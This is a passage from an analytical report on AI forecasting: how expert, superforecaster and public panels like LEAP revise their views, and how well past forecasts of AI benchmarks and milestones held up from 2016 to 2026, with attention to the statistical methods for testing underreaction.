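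Nearer milestones moved much less. For 32 specific tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average. It moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11.

### A panel that asks the same people

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) follows 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and was the first to repeat a question from the first wave, held in summer 2025.

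That question was about AI's impact, not the arrival date of AGI. Panel members gave probabilities for AI's level in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10 (the epoch). The table gives the average expected level among people who answered both times.

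| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The expected level in 2040 suits a revision test because the date is fixed and a rational person expects no change in their estimate on average. Both columns contain the same people, so new members can't explain the rise.

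Individual forecasts moved much more than the averages. Over the nine months, 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than a full point, 11% lowered it by more than a point, and 74% stayed within a point of their earlier forecast. A full point is the difference between electricity and agriculture. If revisions follow a bell curve, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.9, several times the average shift. The many large moves in opposite directions suggest that people interpreted the news differently or that their answers were noisy.

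The experts' rise is probably not due to sampling error. With a standard deviation of 0.9 and around 200 experts, the standard error would be 0.06, less than a third of the rise. But this standard error only accounts for which experts were sampled, not for any effect of the nine months of AI news they all saw.

Members who drop out could still distort the result. The comparison includes 264 experts and superforecasters, about two thirds of those in the panel, which is a much larger share than the 49 of 352 respondents matched in 2019. If two thirds of the experts answered twice, the missing third would have had to lower their expected level by 0.4 on average to cancel the average rise of 0.2. That seems unlikely, but members who had lost interest in AI might have been less impressed by it and less willing to answer. Participation also varies from month to month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives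 totals of 277 experts and 58 superforecasters for August and September 2025.

The eighth wave did include a question about AGI, but the report gives no earlier answers to compare. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents forecast when more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

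People quoting these dates can easily overlook the condition. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and a median of 2050 if it arrives by then, gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Their unconditional median is the 62.5th percentile of their conditional forecast, which is around 2057 using the experts' 75th percentile of 2065. A tester who compared a conditional median from one wave with an unconditional median from another would find a false revision of about seven years.

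The next two waves covered other subjects, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. LEAP can't show how its members revise their AGI dates until a later wave repeats the AGI question.

### How repeated questions can change the answers

Asking people a question can change how they answer it later, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. Someone who has never thought about AI in 2040 may give a hasty number, then become curious and read about the subject. Their next answer may differ even if nothing has happened in AI, as Greenblatt's did after a week of thought.

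Conditioning can also make people revise too little. A member who remembers saying 30% may repeat it to appear consistent, or because working out a new number takes effort. Their later revisions will then look like underreaction. Members can also learn what other members think. LEAP published its early results in November 2025, so its superforecasters could have read the experts' higher forecasts before answering again. The gap between the two groups' expected levels fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The narrowing might be a response to the experts' views, to AI news that both groups saw, or to both.

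To measure conditioning, researchers can ask newly recruited people the same question at the same time as the panel. The new recruits must come from the same population and be recruited by the same method. If they give 45% and the existing members give 40%, the news can't explain the difference, because both groups have seen it. Conditioning might explain it, and so might the loss of members with higher forecasts. To tell which, researchers can check whether the people who left had given higher forecasts than those who stayed.

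### What each kind of survey can show about rationality

| Design | What it can measure | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| New people each time | The group's average revision, if the mix of respondents is stable | Whether individuals revise too much or too little |
| Cohorts | The average revision of people who share a fixed trait | The same, since individuals remain hidden |
| Two rounds with the same people | Who revised, in which direction and by how much | Whether one revision predicts the next |
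| Three or more rounds with the same people | Whether individual revisions continue or reverse | Whether a common trend was bad luck, if the rounds are few |

Surveys that ask different people each time can still show that respondents as a group failed to use public information, if something respondents knew in 2022 predicts how the average forecast changed by 2023. But the HLMI series has only three rounds, which give two revisions, and almost any fact from 2016 and 2022 could be made to fit them.

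Past changes in the average are a less reliable guide, because private information can make the average drift even when the group is rational. The AI Impacts record shows a small rise followed by a large one. Researchers may have been slow to react before 2022, or they may have been rational and surprised by what happened afterwards. The record also doesn't show whether the people who raised their forecasts in 2023 had left them unchanged before.

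Once LEAP has asked the same question three times, its data will allow further tests. A tester could check whether people who raised their expected level by more than a point later raised it further or lowered it again. The tester could also calculate each person's excess movement from the probabilities that person gave to each level.

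## Checking forecasters against milestones that have been reached

AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can measure how wrong the forecasts of its date were, but many shorter-term forecasts about AI can now be checked. Repeatedly expecting too little progress would support the charge that forecasters underreact, while repeatedly expecting too much would support the charge of hype. So far, forecasters have made both errors. They expected slightly too much progress before 2021 and far too little for the next few years. Their forecasts for 2025 were fairly accurate, but in 2026 AI has again moved faster than they expected.

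### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

Most of these questions concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. An error about a benchmark doesn't translate directly into an error about AGI. Suppose in 2020 a forecaster expects AI to master a hard maths benchmark in 2030 and AGI to arrive in 2050, but AI masters the benchmark in 2026. If they still think AGI is 20 years beyond the benchmark, their AGI date moves to 2046. If they decide everything takes 60% as long as they thought, it moves to 2038. If they decide the benchmark required less general ability than they had assumed, it can stay at 2050.

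Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the proportional method when they graded *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then shifted this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. The 65% depends on how they weighted the predictions. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven concern computing power.

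There is some evidence that how accurately people forecast benchmarks is a poor guide to whose AGI date is better. In the survey of 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI reviewed, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted research benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later (p = 0.39). Some people expect AGI late because they think benchmarks measure little of what matters, so they can also expect scores to rise quickly.

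### The early record

Around 2021, Metaculus had 259 questions about AI. A review of the resolved questions used the community forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life. Of 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a deadline, the community expected about 17 to resolve yes, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer was 2.5%, but AI questions are rarely independent. Some developments also failed to happen for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, such as nobody having tried.

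The clearer fault was overconfidence. Of 16 questions with numerical answers, only two had answers within the community's middle 50% range, when about eight should have. Eight of the 16 answers came out on the side of faster progress or less safety, and eight on the other side.

AI Impacts' 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers also asked when 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a high-school essay, would be feasible. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had done 10 of them by February 2023, while the researchers' forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts' Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened, was 0.21. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The score would have been worse if the researchers had expected every task 1.5 times sooner or 1.5 times later. Levermore first calculated a score of 0.19, before changing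 the verdict on two tasks.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, also found no bias in the 2016 forecasts, with six errors in each direction. His verdicts differ from Levermore's on only one task, the essay. The meaning of "feasible" is a harder problem. The survey called a task feasible if a leading laboratory that chose to do it could succeed within a year, but Levermore counted only what laboratories had publicly done. For instance, AI had not beaten the best players of the video game Angry Birds, but perhaps no leading laboratory had made a serious attempt. If several of the tasks Levermore counted as not yet done were in fact feasible, the researchers had expected too little progress.

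AI Impacts asked about the same tasks in 2022, and this time Alexander found that AI had done nine earlier than the researchers expected and none later. None could have been later, because he was writing in 2023 and all the median dates were 2024 or later. The nine early ones are better evidence, since the researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. AI had done some of them before the survey. For example, it beat champion poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that task was 2027. ChatGPT completed five of the tasks about three months after the survey, though the researchers' median forecasts had been four to ten years away.

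Alexander suspects that people name a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever year it is. In the six years between the two surveys, the median task's forecast date moved three years later. The passage of time could explain a slip of that size for tasks that AI still couldn't do, but for tasks it had already done, the researchers can't have been following the news closely.

### The surprises of 2021 to 2025

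In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest to forecast scores on two benchmarks, MATH (competition maths problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects). According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the actual scores were far into the upper tail of the forecasts. Forecasts in a second contest, for 2023, were again too low. Machine-learning researchers had improved by then, but superforecasters still underestimated the scores. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the experts were further off than the forecasters, so the two accounts disagree about which group did worse, though both say the forecasts were too low.

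A larger tournament in 2022 had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
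|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A combination of outcomes can't be more likely than its least likely part, so the superforecasters' forecasts imply at most a 2.3% chance of this combination, and the experts' at most 8.6%. It was a big surprise, but perhaps only one, because a single unexpected improvement in language models could have caused all four results.

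The forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, such as how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, so they did not have a general tendency to underestimate change. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups were no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of current trends.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

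The 421 respondents to the survey that Epoch AI reviewed forecast where things would stand at the end of 2025.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
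| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. On the benchmarks, respondents' 80% ranges contained the result between 70% and 87% of the time, so they judged their own uncertainty reasonably well. On revenue, the ranges contained the result only 58% of the time, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. But even someone who had started from the correct $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would have forecast about $19 billion.

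Cotra thinks her forecasts for 2026 have been too low so far. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she scored ten predictions from January. She had given AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of December, such as solving the hardest problem at the year's Mathematical Olympiad, and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, such as planning a wedding, so she expected it to manage five of the ten. By 13 August it had probably managed three, and she counted a fourth, research-level mathematics, as achieved in spirit. If successes came at a steady rate, she should have seen about three by then. She estimates that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but a difference of one task is very little evidence for that.

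In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model, already close to the median forecast for the end of the year.

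### Did the errors change sign?

A forecaster who underreacts should make errors in the same direction until they catch up. Comparing the studies in date order can't test this well, because each surveyed different people. Three forecasters have scores for both 2025 and 2026, and all three forecasters' scores changed sign between the two years.

Cotra came third among the 421 respondents for 2025. She reported on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Her 2026 forecasts were too low on capabilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland also overestimated progress in 2025. Their scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project was reporting that coding agents had improved faster than it expected.

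This is poor evidence for a lasting habit of underestimating AI. The forecasters may instead have lowered their expectations too far after a disappointing year. That explanation doesn't fit Cotra's forecast of the length of tasks that AI could complete half the time. According to Cotra, the long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she chose 24 because progress might have sped up. Her forecast was too low because progress sped up more than she had allowed for. The explanation fits Kokotajlo and Lifland better, since both had moved their AGI dates later during 2025.

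A hit rate can't show whether a forecaster's timelines are predictably too long or too short, because it doesn't record the direction of the misses. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, has graded 69 of its own predictions: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Some of the predictions are about politics or business, where a miss may have nothing to do with the speed of AI progress.

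If people learn from their errors, those who expected too little progress should later have shortened their AGI timelines the most. Superforecasters, who did worse than experts on the AI questions in a 2022 tournament, show some sign of this. Hadshar reports that their median date for advanced AI in that tournament was 2060, compared with 2046 for experts. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The years aren't comparable across the two studies, because they defined AI differently and LEAP asked for a date assuming AGI arrives before 2100. But within each study both groups answered the same question, and the superforecasters' median went from 14 years later than the experts' to three years earlier.

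LEAP's superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's impact about twice as much as its experts did, and in that case the same people answered both times. Still, the 2022 date came from only about two dozen experts, and a different group might have given a different date. A proper test would match each person's errors with their later revisions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a plan to identify the institute's most accurate panellists and look at their other beliefs, which would be a first step toward such a test.

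### Regressing errors on revisions

A forecaster can expect too little AI progress every year and still respond correctly to each new model. The regression of forecast errors on revisions that economists use for inflation forecasts separates this bias from underreaction to news. A positive slope β means that forecasts moved too little in response to news, while a positive constant a means that they were too low regardless of the news.

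For a yes-or-no question, the outcome is 1 or 0. Suppose that after a new model comes out, forecasters raise their forecasts on 100 questions about faster progress from 30% to 45%, and 60 of the questions resolve yes. The revision was 15 points, and the outcomes average 15 points above the later forecast. This could mean that β is 1 and forecasters revised by only half as much as they should have, or that a is 15 points and they are always too pessimistic. To tell these apart, the tester needs questions on which forecasts fell. Those should resolve yes less often than the later forecast implies if forecasters underreact, and more often if they are always too pessimistic.

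For each question, the tester needs the result and two dated forecasts from the same people. The earlier forecast should be replaced with its no-news value. The test needs many questions because a single yes-or-no outcome is so noisy. If revisions have a standard deviation of 10 points and outcomes differ from forecasts by about 45 points, the standard error of β is roughly 4.5/√n. A β of 1 would equal two standard errors with about 80 independent questions, but an 80% chance of detecting it at that threshold would require about 160.

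None of these accuracy studies ran the regression. Metaculus stores its past forecasts, so somebody could run it there, though the 41 yes-or-no questions in the review from around 2021 would have been too few. The closest thing to a result is one observation from Epoch AI. Soon after the 2025 survey opened, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was around 10% above it. This looks like slight overreaction. However, the 25% was OpenAI's own measurement, and Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%, so later respondents may have reacted correctly to a number that was too high.

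Alexander also lists the 2016 and 2022 median forecasts for each survey task. For the nine tasks he scored as early in the 2022 survey, regressing the error in the 2022 date on the revision since 2016 gives a β of −0.54. A negative slope would normally indicate overreaction, but here it is almost inevitable. AI completed all nine tasks between 2019 and 2023, so the error depends mostly on the 2022 forecast, and a later forecast makes the error more negative and the revision more positive.

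Adding one more task, proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, reverses the sign of β, to +0.12. The researchers' median date for this task was 2066 in 2016 and 2037 in 2022. AI did it in 2026, so they had moved their forecast 29 years in the right direction and were still 11 years too late. Because the sign of β depends on one task, the regression can't settle whether researchers underreacted.

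### Which questions people ask, and which get answers

People tend to write questions about benchmarks on which AI is already improving, and they stop reporting scores on benchmarks that nobody works on. This selection limits what the results show about AGI, which also requires abilities that no popular benchmark measures. It needn't bias the forecasts, because forecasters can see which benchmark a question concerns. Cotra notes that she chose her 2026 tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. The 2016 survey included laundry and Lego as well as language, and its errors in the two directions roughly balanced. The large underestimates in the 2022 tournament were all on language and mathematics.

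Selection after the forecast distorts the record more. Suppose forecasters give ten milestones a 50% chance each, and AI reaches five. If nobody resolves two of the failures, the record shows five successes out of eight, and the forecasters appear to have underestimated AI progress. Some questions do go unresolved. A Metaculus user who wrote many of the site's AI questions promised to resolve up to 40 that were overdue, and 18 months later had not done so. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks in 2025, which left one of that year's survey questions without an answer.

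When questions ask when something will happen, the ones that have resolved overrepresent events that came early, even if everybody resolves them promptly. If the community expects an event in 2040, for example, the question can resolve by 2021 only if the event comes early. Of the 41 such questions in the Metaculus review, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the community expected. But the community had given 11 questions at least a 25% chance of resolving by then, and its forecasts implied that about seven of those would resolve. Only four had, which suggests that events were coming later than expected.

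The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* avoids part of this problem, because its organisers fixed the questions in advance and the answers are due at the end of December. If some respondents also took the 2025 survey, a tester could compare their errors in both years.
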